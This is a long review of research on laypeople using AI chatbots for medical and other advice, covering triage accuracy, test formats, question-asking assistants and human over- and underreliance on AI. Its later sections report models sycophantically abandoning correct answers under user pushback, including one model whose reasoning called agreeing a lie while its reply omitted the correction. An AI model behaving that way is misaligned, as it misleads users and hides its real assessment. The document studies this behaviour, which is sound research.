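GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when given the full scenario, but in only 65.7% when in conversation with participants. This 29-point drop came before participants had an answer to judge. The share fell by at least another 31 points between the conversation and the participants' final answers. At most 53% of the participants who saw GPT-4o mention a relevant condition named one themselves, which is more a failure to recognise a good answer than to ask for one.

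Missing facts may not explain all of the first 29 points, because the researchers asked the models directly for relevant conditions, whereas a participant might have asked only how to relieve the pain. However, 65.7% is a generous figure, because a relevant condition counted if the model mentioned it at any point in the conversation, even among several wrong ones.

The models were much weaker at choosing the right level of care. Given the full scenario, they chose correctly in 56.3% of cases on average. Participants using them did so in less than 44.2% of cases, and the control group did about as well. Across all four groups, participants were right 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. GPT-4o and Command R+ did significantly better alone than with participants. Llama 3 did not, so even a participant who described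 everything to it perfectly would have had only about an even chance of good advice on where to go.

### Incomplete messages and model errors

To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine never did. One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about the pain but not its location, severity or frequency, which might have pointed to gallstones.

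Several other participants relied on narrow, closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The model's answer can be correct and still omit the more dangerous causes, because the user asked about only one.

The models also made mistakes that had little to do with missing facts. In two conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the participant supplied more detail. In two others, the model focused on a minor term in the message ("pre-eclampsia" in one, "Saudi Arabia" in the other) and wrote about that instead of the problem. One model gave a participant in the UK a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were on the doctors' lists. Some participants recovered from such errors. In the kidney-stone scenario, Llama 3 first misread the symptoms,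 but the participant guided it to the right conclusion.

It is harder to say whether the user or the model was at fault when GPT-4o gave opposite advice in response to two similar messages about a bleed around the brain. Both participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the one whom GPT-4o sent to emergency care mentioned the most telling symptom of a bleed, that the headache had come on suddenly. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* counts such cases as a fault in the models, which gave very different answers to slight variations in the question.

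Even so, much of the fault was in GPT-4o's answer. A terrible headache with a stiff neck and light sensitivity can also mean meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this scenario. Telling someone with meningitis to lie down in a dark room is dangerous too. A doctor who heard those three symptoms would have asked how the headache started.

Thirty conversations are too few to determine how much of the 29-point loss came from users and how much from models. The participants were also acting as patients. They had the relevant facts in writing, which real patients do not, but real patients can feel their symptoms and have a stronger reason to keep talking. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

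### Why exams and simulated patients gave the wrong picture

Developers often test medical models on questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues tested each model on 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared its scores with the results of the people who had used it. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for humans, but their scores were largely unrelated to participants' results. For several pairings of model and scenario, the model scored over 80% on the exam questions while participants using it were right less than 20% of the time.

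The models could answer exam questions about gallstones, but the question writers had already picked out the relevant facts and put them in medical language. In the trial, participants had to do this themselves, and the exam could not measure how well a model would perform if they did it badly.

Having a second language model play the patient is cheaper than recruiting people. Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o as the patient in 300 conversations, telling it that it had no medical knowledge and should use everyday language. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, well above the real participants on both.

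The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios real participants would find difficult. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another for choosing the right level of care, real participants scored only 2 to 3 points higher. Simulated and real scores for naming conditions were unrelated. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, simulated patients either always or never chose the right level of care, while real participants given the same scenario disagreed with one another.

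A likely reason is that a language model still has its medical knowledge after being told it has none. It was trained on many descriptions of sudden headaches, so it tends to mention the suddenness. It also describes a case in much the same way each time, whereas the 600 answers in each group of the trial came from more than 300 people who had different ideas about what to mention.

### Trials with newer models

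GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ date from 2024, and current models are far more capable. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether users would benefit. If people keep describing their symptoms in the same way, a better model might only widen the gap between the AI's performance alone and the team's, though a model that asked good questions could narrow it.

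To settle the matter, a trial would have to test a model from 2025 or 2026 alone on complete cases, then give it to laypeople and score their decisions. No published trial appears to have done this. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) is by far the largest recent study. In it, 13,917 Fitbit users in the United States described their real symptoms to an assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the researchers scored the assistant's list of possible diagnoses, not what users concluded from it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial that gave patients a chatbot to use before they saw a specialist, but its main outcomes were consultation length, care coordination and ease of communication.

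A Chinese trial has the most suitable design. Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* describes a comparison of people using the DeepSeek model with doctors, the model alone, and people using a search engine. The sponsor, Huazhong University of Science and Technology, enrolled 6,360 participants and completed the trial in July 2025 but does not seem to have published the results.

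### The dispute over test formats

Since there are no such trials, most of the evidence on newer models comes from tests without users, and researchers disagree about what those tests measure. In the best-known result, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant for consumers, under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. They gave it written cases and told it to answer with a letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), even if it would normally ask a question first.

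In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argued that much of this figure came from the evaluation format. They wrote their own asthma case and gave it to each of five models 25 times in each of two formats. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care all 25 times in free text, but only 4 times when it had to choose a letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 25 to none. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

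From an early round of these experiments, the researchers concluded that natural conversation rescues triage. They have since withdrawn that as a general claim, because their second experiment pointed the other way. It used the original study's own 60 cases, with six models. The 51.6% had come from only four of those cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, which the original researchers had presented in 16 variants each. For the basic version of the same four cases, the share of answers scored as under-triage depended heavily on the format:

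| What the model received | How it had to answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original prompt | Letter | 17% |
| Original wording without the answer instructions | Free text | 35% |
| Same facts rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 50% |
| Same facts rewritten as a patient's message | Letter | 21% |

Free text looked worst here, but every free-text answer counted as a miss was labeled C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For the ketoacidosis case without lab results, the models' typical advice was to check glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. The scorers were told to judge the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they often recorded C.

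Neither side of the dispute is therefore clearly right. Forcing a choice made the models look much worse in one experiment and better in the other. The 51.6% and the 17% are both poor estimates of how often chatbots miss emergencies, because both rest on four cases. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested the underlying models rather than ChatGPT Health itself, which had under-triaged one of the four cases in their basic version.

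Neither side measured what users leave out. Even the messages written in a patient's voice kept every fact from the original case, because the researchers wanted to change only the format. Conditional advice may also be sound to a doctor but hard for an untrained person to use. For example, someone told to go to hospital if their ketones are high has to know what ketones are and how to test for them.

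The free-text answers offered a partial remedy. Fraile Navarro and colleagues report that 60% of them made more urgent care depend on information the model did not have, and 37% asked the patient a question. If a test scores only the first reply, such answers count as indecision. The researchers want future tests to supply scripted answers to the model's questions and score the advice that follows.

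### Assistants that ask for missing facts

If users do not know which facts matter, the AI can ask for them, as a doctor would. Chatbots have not usually done this by default. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), people brought their own health questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 90.1% of its first replies contained no question.

Sayres and colleagues built an alternative assistant from the same model and trained it to ask for missing context. In their main comparison, 130 people tried both assistants without knowing which was which. They found the question-asking one more helpful and better tailored to their situation, though they did not clearly prefer it for future use. Conversations about symptoms also lasted longer with it, averaging 5.0 turns instead of 3.3. These results measure satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with a conversation that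 leads them to the wrong conclusion.

In one round of the interviews that led up to this comparison, the assistant put its questions inside or after long answers, and only one of ten participants replied to them directly. Another participant took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". Sayres and colleagues fixed this by moving the answer into a separate column, so that only the questions appeared in the main conversation. In an earlier round, eight of ten participants preferred an assistant that asked questions for at least four turns before giving any answer, so users may be less impatient with questions than designers fear.

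Breda and colleagues provide the best evidence that an assistant is more accurate when it asks questions. They randomly assigned their Fitbit users to one of five versions of the assistant. One behaved like an ordinary chatbot and let the user lead. Two worked through the questions that medical students learn to ask, about where the symptom is, when it began, how severe it is and what makes it better or worse. The last two chose their own questions. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the assistant's top five diagnoses included the one the user had received from a healthcare provider.

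The four interviewing versions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the ordinary one, and each beat it individually. The standard questions led to a correct list in 77.5% of cases and the model's own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. So an assistant may not need special interviewing skill, as long as something makes it interview the user.

Participant selection weakens this result somewhat. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants supplied a usable diagnosis, and some already had that diagnosis when they opened the chat, so they may have known which symptoms to report. The researchers also excluded conversations with too little information for any assessment, presumably those in which users omitted the most. If the ordinary chatbot produced more of these conversations, the benefit of interviewing is larger than reported.

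A general-purpose chatbot has to decide whether it knows enough to answer, unlike an assistant that always interviews the user, and current models are bad at this. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) turned existing records of medical consultations and patients' questions into 500 cases in which the patient reveals more with each message. After each message, the right response is either to ask for more information or to recommend self-care, a routine appointment or urgent care. The study tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 269 of these decision points.

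At 74 of the points, the right response was to ask a question. The models did so only 19.0% of the time when they received just the patient's words, and 33.5% of the time when they also received a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The most common mistake was recommending a routine appointment too early, which happened in 338 of the 814 replies given with the instruction. A patient who accepts this cautious-sounding advice may stop talking before mentioning a symptom that would have shown the case was urgent.

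The models did better once the patient had revealed everything. With the instruction, they were right 73.9% of the time on the final message of a case, compared with 58.4% across all messages. They were right at every step in only 34.9% of cases. A test that used only the complete case would have missed most of these failures, as the exam questions did in the Oxford trial.

Different instructions could raise the 33.5%. The phrase "action-oriented" could easily discourage a model from asking, and nobody told the models to ask before advising. The scoring may also have undercounted questions. Hua and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to assign one label to each reply, even if the reply mixed advice with questions. One of the two people who checked a sample agreed with its labels only 85% of the time. The researchers also capped the length of replies, which may have affected about 9% of them and could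 have cut off questions, since models often put those at the end.

The smaller experiment by Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tried a more direct instruction. They wrote four cases that begin with a vague message and ran them on three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as of July 2026. Without any instruction, the first reply included home-care advice in 9 of 12 runs. It also asked at least three questions relevant to urgency in 8 of the 12, so these models asked questions but gave advice without waiting for the answers. When they were instructed to ask a few important questions first, none of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice.

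The instruction affected the timing of the models' questions more reliably than their content. In the vomiting case, asking about long-term illness or regular medication would have uncovered the insulin. None of the three models asked about either in its first reply without the instruction, and only one did with it. The models were more careful when the patient's opening words sounded alarming. All three responded to "chest hurt" with warnings and questions even without the instruction, but for "leg sore maybe pulled it" they suggested treatment for a strained muscle before asking anything about blood clots. That patient had one swollen calf after a long journey and was using hormonal contraception, which raises the risk of a clot.

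There are only four cases, and they were chosen to illustrate the problem, so these counts are weak evidence of how often it happens. They do suggest a reason to prefer a fixed list of questions over letting the model choose its own, even though Breda and colleagues found no clear difference in average accuracy. Their fixed list always asked about existing risk factors, so it would have given the diabetic patient a chance to mention diabetes. The patient with the sore leg might still have answered no, because many people would not think of a contraceptive as a risk factor unless the question named it.

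## How untrained users judge the answer

After receiving an answer, a user still has to decide whether to believe it. In the Oxford trial, participants' final answers often left out a relevant condition that GPT-4o had mentioned. This is underreliance, and accepting a wrong answer is overreliance.

The same person can make both errors, trusting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one, in a single conversation. Suppose someone with a cold asks a chatbot whether a decongestant is safe with their blood pressure tablets. They have no idea, so when the chatbot wrongly says it is, they take the decongestant. They then ask whether antibiotics cure colds. The chatbot correctly explains that they don't, but the person has always believed they do and asks their doctor for some anyway.

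This person judged both answers by whether they sounded right. A pharmacist would have compared each answer with what they knew about the drugs. Someone without that knowledge has to rely on how fluent and confident the answer sounds and whether it fits what they already believe. Fluency and confidence help somewhat in judging human advisers, who tend to hesitate when they are unsure, but a language model can word a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. Checking an answer against existing beliefs works well unless a belief is wrong, in which case it makes the correct answer seem less likely.

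If this is how untrained users judge, they will mostly overrely on AI where they have no opinion and underrely on it where they have a firm one. That would help explain why Kong and colleagues estimate that the ChatBench workers, who answered before they saw the AI's response, gave it so little weight. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes an experiment with a similar result. Participants did better after receiving advice, but improved less than they could have, partly because they gave their own judgment too much weight. They also struggled to apply what they knew about an adviser to a single decision. They could accept that an expert knew more than they did on average, "but not in this particular case".

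### How an average can hide lost corrections

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of measurements on this problem, with 35,613 judgments from 416 online raters on 3,957 items related to AI oversight. Raters decided, for example, whether a chatbot was lying, whether a robot's plan was dangerous or whether a claim about another culture was true. At least three people rated each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

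Some raters worked alone, and others had one of two kinds of help. In the first, Anthropic's Sonnet model suggested up to three answers, with a short reason for each. Shi and colleagues shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence so that raters would not simply pick the answer with the highest confidence. In the second, Google's Gemini model split the task into smaller questions, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater, who could also edit the model's answers.

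| | People alone | People with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Sonnet's suggested answers** | | |
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Items Sonnet got right | about 76% | about 84% |
| **Gemini's smaller questions** | | |
| All items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Items Gemini got right | about 78% | about 89% |

The AI's suggestions changed many answers but had little effect on overall accuracy, because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Out of every 1,000 items, Sonnet alone got 347 wrong. People working alone answered 127 of those correctly, but people with Sonnet's suggestions answered only about 71 correctly, a loss of 56. On the 653 items that Sonnet got right, its suggestions gained people about 48 correct answers. The net change was a loss of 8 in 1,000, or 0.8 percentage points. With Gemini, people lost about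 53 correct answers and gained about 73.

The 56 items that people lost matter more than the 48 they gained. Anyone who used Sonnet's answers directly would already have had the 48. On the 56, the AI was wrong and a person could have corrected it, which is the reason for having a person check an AI at all. With AI help, raters also approved more of the robot plans, both safe ones and dangerous ones written out in detail. Their accuracy on the safe plans rose, but on the detailed dangerous plans it fell from 89.7% alone to 81.2% with Sonnet and 84.9% with Gemini.

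Shuffling Sonnet's suggestions did not make raters independent of it. When Sonnet's favorite answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, only 11% of raters who chose from the list picked the right answer on lie-detection items, and 16% on items about which of two replies a person had preferred. Choosing at random would have been right at least a third of the time. Raters did not know which answer Sonnet favored, so something in the answers, perhaps the reasons that came with them, must have led raters to its favorite.

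Gemini was supposed to leave the uncertain parts of each task to the rater, but it rarely left much. On the questions about culture, it filled in 96% of the smaller answers, and in 86.5% of sessions the rater had no blanks to fill. As a result, raters mostly looked over the AI's answers instead of sharing the work.

These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records do not show that they assigned raters at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Some groups were also very small. Only 11 people judged the robot plans without AI, so a few careful raters could account for much of the apparent fall in accuracy on dangerous plans. Each kind of help came from only one model, so the results do not separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model.

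Results also differed a great deal between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is fair to treat groups differently, but Sonnet's suggestions lowered it by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions. On those factual questions, raters may have seen worse suggestions than Sonnet's scores imply, because Shi and colleagues scored Sonnet with web search but gave raters suggestions from Sonnet without it. Even so, two quite different kinds of help each cut people's accuracy on the model's errors by about 15 points, which is unlikely to be due only to who happened to be in each group.

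### Answers from an AI that is usually wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 3,132 people, randomly assigned to work with or without AI. The researchers asked them six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that people seldom write about online and used a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got them wrong almost every time.

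In the first four experiments, participants in the AI groups could ask for the model's answer to each question. In the fifth, which the researchers call Study 4, the answer appeared automatically. In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
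| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In every experiment, people with access to AI almost stopped saying "I don't know". The biggest drop was in Study 1b, from 44% of answers to 3%. Across the groups with no money at stake, accuracy fell from about 27% without AI to 9% with it. Since people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, some of them must have given up correct answers that they knew or would have guessed.

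Study 2 also asked participants how confident they were, on a scale from 0 to 100. With no AI and no money at stake, their average confidence was 30 and they got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy as a group. With AI, their confidence rose to 76 while their accuracy fell to 10%.

Financial stakes helped a little. Participants asked for the AI's answer less often when they could lose money by doing so (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in Study 3), and they got more questions right. But they still lost more money with access to the AI than without it, an average of about 6 cents per question compared with about half a cent, based on the figures from Study 3.

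The fall in accuracy from 27% to 9% shows very little about what happens with a reliable AI, because the model chosen was nearly always wrong. If participants had adopted the answers of a nearly always correct model just as readily, their accuracy would have risen sharply. Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest, about the vehicle that a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they were often right about the others. Someone who copied their answers could well have beaten the unaided 27%, in which case a confidence of 76 might have been reasonable, and so might rarely saying "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually correct.

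The participants could not tell a wrong answer by reading it, and that finding probably does carry over to a reliable AI. Such an AI is still wrong sometimes, and its wrong answers look much like the rest. The participants had few other ways to find out, since they encountered the AI on only six questions. The researchers did not record whether anyone looked the answers up. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer makes people feel more readily that they know enough to respond, but they did not vary fluency, so people may instead have assumed that an AI would know.

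Marcoccia and colleagues' participants deferred to the advice they were given, but people typically move only about a third of the way from their own view towards an adviser's, according to earlier work the paper cites. A likely reason is that the participants were asked about the color of a cartoon turtle, and few people have a view on that.

### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) measured how much people gain from a chatbot's right answers, as well as how its wrong ones affect them. Shaw and Nave used hidden instructions to make the chatbot answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly, at random. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants took an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. The test's best-known question asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball together cost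 $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

Participants could ignore the chatbot, but they consulted it on more than half of the questions. Compared with people who had no chatbot, their accuracy in the first experiment was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after it had made errors. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning the adoption of an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where a person hands over one defined step, such as arithmetic to a calculator, and keeps control of the rest.

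The accuracy of a user who follows a chatbot closely depends on the chatbot's accuracy. If right answers always raised people's accuracy by 25 points and wrong ones lowered it by 15, access to the chatbot would raise accuracy on average as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time. If it was right 90% of the time, people with access would be 21 points more accurate than people without it. Cognitive surrender to a good AI therefore often makes people more accurate than thinking alone would. But when the AI is wrong, they will miss some questions that they would have got right on their own.

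The journalist Ana Maria Constantin reports in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (2026) that participants accepted the chatbot's wrong answers 80% of the time. This is consistent with their accuracy falling by only 15 points, because some participants never consulted the chatbot and others accepted wrong answers to questions they would have got wrong anyway.

Shaw and Nave also tried to change the behavior. Time pressure lowered people's accuracy, and correct answers from the chatbot made up for some of the loss. Payment for right answers, together with feedback after each question, raised accuracy. But wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered accuracy in every condition. Participants were more likely to follow these wrong answers if they trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on a measure of reasoning ability.

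### Warnings about AI error

Many chatbots warn users that they can make mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested the effect of such warnings. Participants played doctors who had to diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue containing dark and light cells. For about half the participants, mostly dark cells meant that the patient had the disease, and for the rest, mostly light cells did. A simulated AI labeled 60 images and got 50 right. The ten it got wrong all had the same 60–40 split between the two colors.

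In the first experiment, some of the 175 students learned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some learned that 80% were correct, and the rest received no figure. On the ten images that the AI got wrong, students in the "20% wrong" group made errors 13% of the time, compared with 20% in the "80% correct" group and 29% in the group given no figure. The "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly, although Vicente and Matute recommend emphasizing the error rate. The clear difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no figure, and it was significant only in the second half of the images.

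In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes lowered errors on the images that the AI got wrong from about 30% to 17%. The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group who worked without AI. The warning made little difference while the AI was on. Warned participants made errors on 32% of the images that the AI got wrong, unwarned participants on 35%, and people without AI on only 4%. After the AI was switched off, people who had worked with it repeated its mistake on their own, but the warning seemed to help more. The error rates were then 15% for warned participants, 24% for unwarned participants and 6% for the group without AI.

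Such a warning doesn't identify the wrong answers, which is probably why the results are so uneven. In the first experiment, the students who received no figure followed the AI's mistakes most, even though they later estimated that it had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%. In the third, more than 80% of the people who used the AI reported noticing errors, but they still failed to reject many of its mistakes.

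One advantage of the warnings was that they did not appear to make students worse on the images that the AI got right. But anyone could do this task almost perfectly by looking at the colors. A person who reads a warning above a diagnosis of their chest pain has no similar way to check it. If they heed the warning, they can only trust every answer less, and with an AI that is usually right, this means rejecting many more good answers than bad ones.

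### Showing advice after the user's own answer

Designers can also try to keep users from relying on the AI by making them think first. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this on a task passport officers do every day, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The participants were members of the public, and the AI was a face-recognition program that was right about 92.5% of the time.

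In one experiment, 80 people saw the program's verdict next to half of the pairs and could press a key to see it for the other half. They asked for it on 27% of those pairs and then usually followed it, whether it was right or wrong. When they did not ask, they did better on the pairs the program got wrong and worse on those it got right. These effects roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was the same as when the verdict was always visible. People overrelied on the program when they felt unsure and missed its help when they felt sure.

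In another experiment, 86 people had to give their own answer first. They saw the program's verdict only if it disagreed with them, and could then change their minds. For comparison, they also judged some pairs with the verdict visible from the start.

| Out of every 100 pairs | Verdict visible from the start | Own answer first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program right, person's final answer wrong | 5.6 | 4.0 |
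| Program wrong, person gave in to its verdict | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Program wrong, person had already made the same error | – | 1.9 |
| Person's final answer right | 92.3 | 93.2 |

Kokje and colleagues conclude from the whole series that delaying advice can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance. The experiment with the key fits that conclusion fairly well, although the improvement on the program's errors was not statistically significant. The answer-first experiment fits it less well. People gave in to wrong verdicts less often, but in 1.9 pairs out of 100 they had already made the program's mistake themselves, so no disagreement prompted them to look again. Overall, they ended up with the program's wrong answer in 2.8 pairs out of 100, compared with 2.1 when they saw its verdict from the start. They also ended up wrong less often when the program was right, so underreliance fell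 instead of rising. Only nine of the 120 pairs had a wrong verdict, so the figures for those pairs could easily be different with other faces.

Underreliance is clearer in how people responded to disagreement. When their first answer was wrong and the program's was right, the face-matchers kept their own 41% of the time. The radiologists in the knee-scan study kept theirs in 84% of such cases. The face-matchers had some sense of when to hold out, since they abandoned a right answer for the program's wrong one only 16% of the time. They were more confident when they correctly rejected the program's verdict than when they made an error, but no more confident when they correctly accepted it.

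Whether to delay advice depends on which error does more harm. Kokje and colleagues suggest delaying it where the stakes are high, as at passport control, because skepticism is safer there. They also point out that underreliance is the greater worry when the AI is far better than the person, as it often is in face matching. Both conditions hold at passport control, so the two points conflict.

### Displays of accuracy and confidence

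A user who cannjudge an answer might still use a number that indicates how much to trust it. The number can describe the AI's overall record or its confidence in one answer. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues tested both kinds in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026), again with pairs of faces.

In a test of how overall accuracy figures affect judgment, 94 students were told that an AI program was 95% accurate, that it was 70% accurate, or nothing about its accuracy. The program was the same each time and was right in about 93% of cases. Students given no figure were the most accurate, and those told 70% were the least accurate of the groups with AI, but these differences were small enough to be chance. An overall accuracy figure has the same weakness as a warning, because it applies equally to every answer. No group of students, taken as a whole, was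 more accurate than the program alone.

The researchers showed a similarity score, from 0 to 100%, next to each of the program's verdicts. A pair counted as a match if it scored above 60%, so the further a score was from 60%, the clearer the verdict. This is similar to a confidence display, but users have to do some of the interpreting themselves. Someone might read "mismatch, 25%" as an unsure verdict when it is a fairly firm one.

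The score raised the accuracy of 75 participants by 1.1 points, and only on pairs where the program was right. On pairs where the program was wrong, they did slightly worse with the score than without it, but the difference was not significant. This is unsurprising because the verdict comes from the score. When the program wrongly declares a match, the score next to it is always above 60% and appears to confirm the mistake. At most, the score can show that the decision was close, but the program can also be wrong when the decision was not close.

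In one version of the other set of face-matching experiments, people saw every verdict but had to press a key to see the score. They did so for 20% of the wrong verdicts and 12% of the right ones, so they had some sense of when the program was wrong. But right verdicts were much more common, so they still made up nearly nine in ten of the cases in which people asked for the score. People who asked were also less likely to follow the verdict, which made them less accurate when it was right and did more harm than good overall.

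All of these displays show the user the AI's conclusion. Another option is to show only the evidence. In a fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the search results and evidence it had found but not its verdict. This approach suits fact-checking because most people can tell whether a news report supports a claim. But a layperson shown a chest X-ray with the suspicious area marked and no diagnosis would have little idea what to make of it.

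## How a user's mistakes change what the AI says

A language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so a user's false premises, leading questions and wrong corrections can affect its next answer. An AI that gets 95% of test questions right may therefore do worse with a user who keeps telling it false things.

Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot how much they will save on a $100 jacket if a shop takes 20% off and then another 20% off at the till. The chatbot says 36%, because the second discount applies to $80. The shopper objects that 20 and 20 make 40. The chatbot explains the calculation again and keeps its answer. The shopper says they have worked in retail for years and asks whether the chatbot is sure. The chatbot then apologizes and agrees that the saving is 40%.

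The chatbot abandoned the right answer in that third reply, although the shopper had mentioned their work history but no fact about this sale. A test that recorded only the first reply would have marked the chatbot correct. If the shopper had reported a sign saying that both discounts come off the full price, 40% would have been right, and the chatbot should have changed its answer.

### When the user disputes a right answer

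Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Laban and colleagues found in 2024 that models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when asked "are you sure?", according to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026). Newer models do much better on simple tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tried an older set of sycophancy questions on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found no sycophancy in 22 of 24 conditions. Harder tests still find plenty of sycophancy.

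Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026), in *TrussTutor-Bench*, gave 13 models correct student solutions to engineering problems about trusses, the triangular frames that hold up bridges and roofs. The student insisted that the solution was wrong and asked where the mistake was. On problems they had solved themselves, the models rejected between 1.6% (Gemini 4 Argon) and 50.0% (GLM-5.3-Flash) of the correct solutions. A model's skill at solving the problems did not reliably predict how often it rejected correct solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92.0% of the problems but rejected 25.5% of the correct solutions to those it had solved.

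The student also said that their professor and the answer key had a different result, which would be a good reason to check again. But a model that could solve the problem should have found that the work was right when it checked. However, Apostolakis and colleagues never asked about correct work in a neutral way, so some rejections may come from the models' general tendency to find fault.

Persistence makes matters worse. In *SPINE* (2026), Tang, Wei and colleagues had a language model play a mistaken user who argued for a false belief for up to 25 turns, with a new argument each time. They counted a position as lost only when the model asserted the false belief as fact. Their totals include questions that the model got wrong from the start. Without those, the shares of right answers lost are:

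| Model | Lost after up to 4 challenges | Lost after up to 24 challenges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 97% |

Few real users would argue 24 times about one fact, so the first column is more useful. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its score. A human checked 100 verdicts and agreed with 88.

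When a model gives in to a user's mistake, its written reasoning may still contain the correct position. Where Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning, this was true of 50% to 89% of the replies they analyzed in which the model gave in. In one conversation, the user believed that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly said that they detect metal, and gave in only in its twelfth reply. Its reasoning for that reply described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out.

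Patients often suggest their own diagnosis when they describe symptoms. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine models respond when that diagnosis is wrong. After each model diagnosed a written case, a simulated patient insisted three times on a wrong diagnosis without adding any symptoms. The models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a plausible alternative to the right one. Those plausible alternatives lowered accuracy on exam-style cases by 11.3 to 31.9 percentage points, depending on the model.

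When a patient merely disagreed, without naming any illness, the model changed its leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations. Models often moved to a diagnosis that nobody had suggested. The better models were hard to convince of an invented disease. Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted one, while the older Gemma 3 27B did so half the time. Manoranjan and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the results may differ for people who use it.

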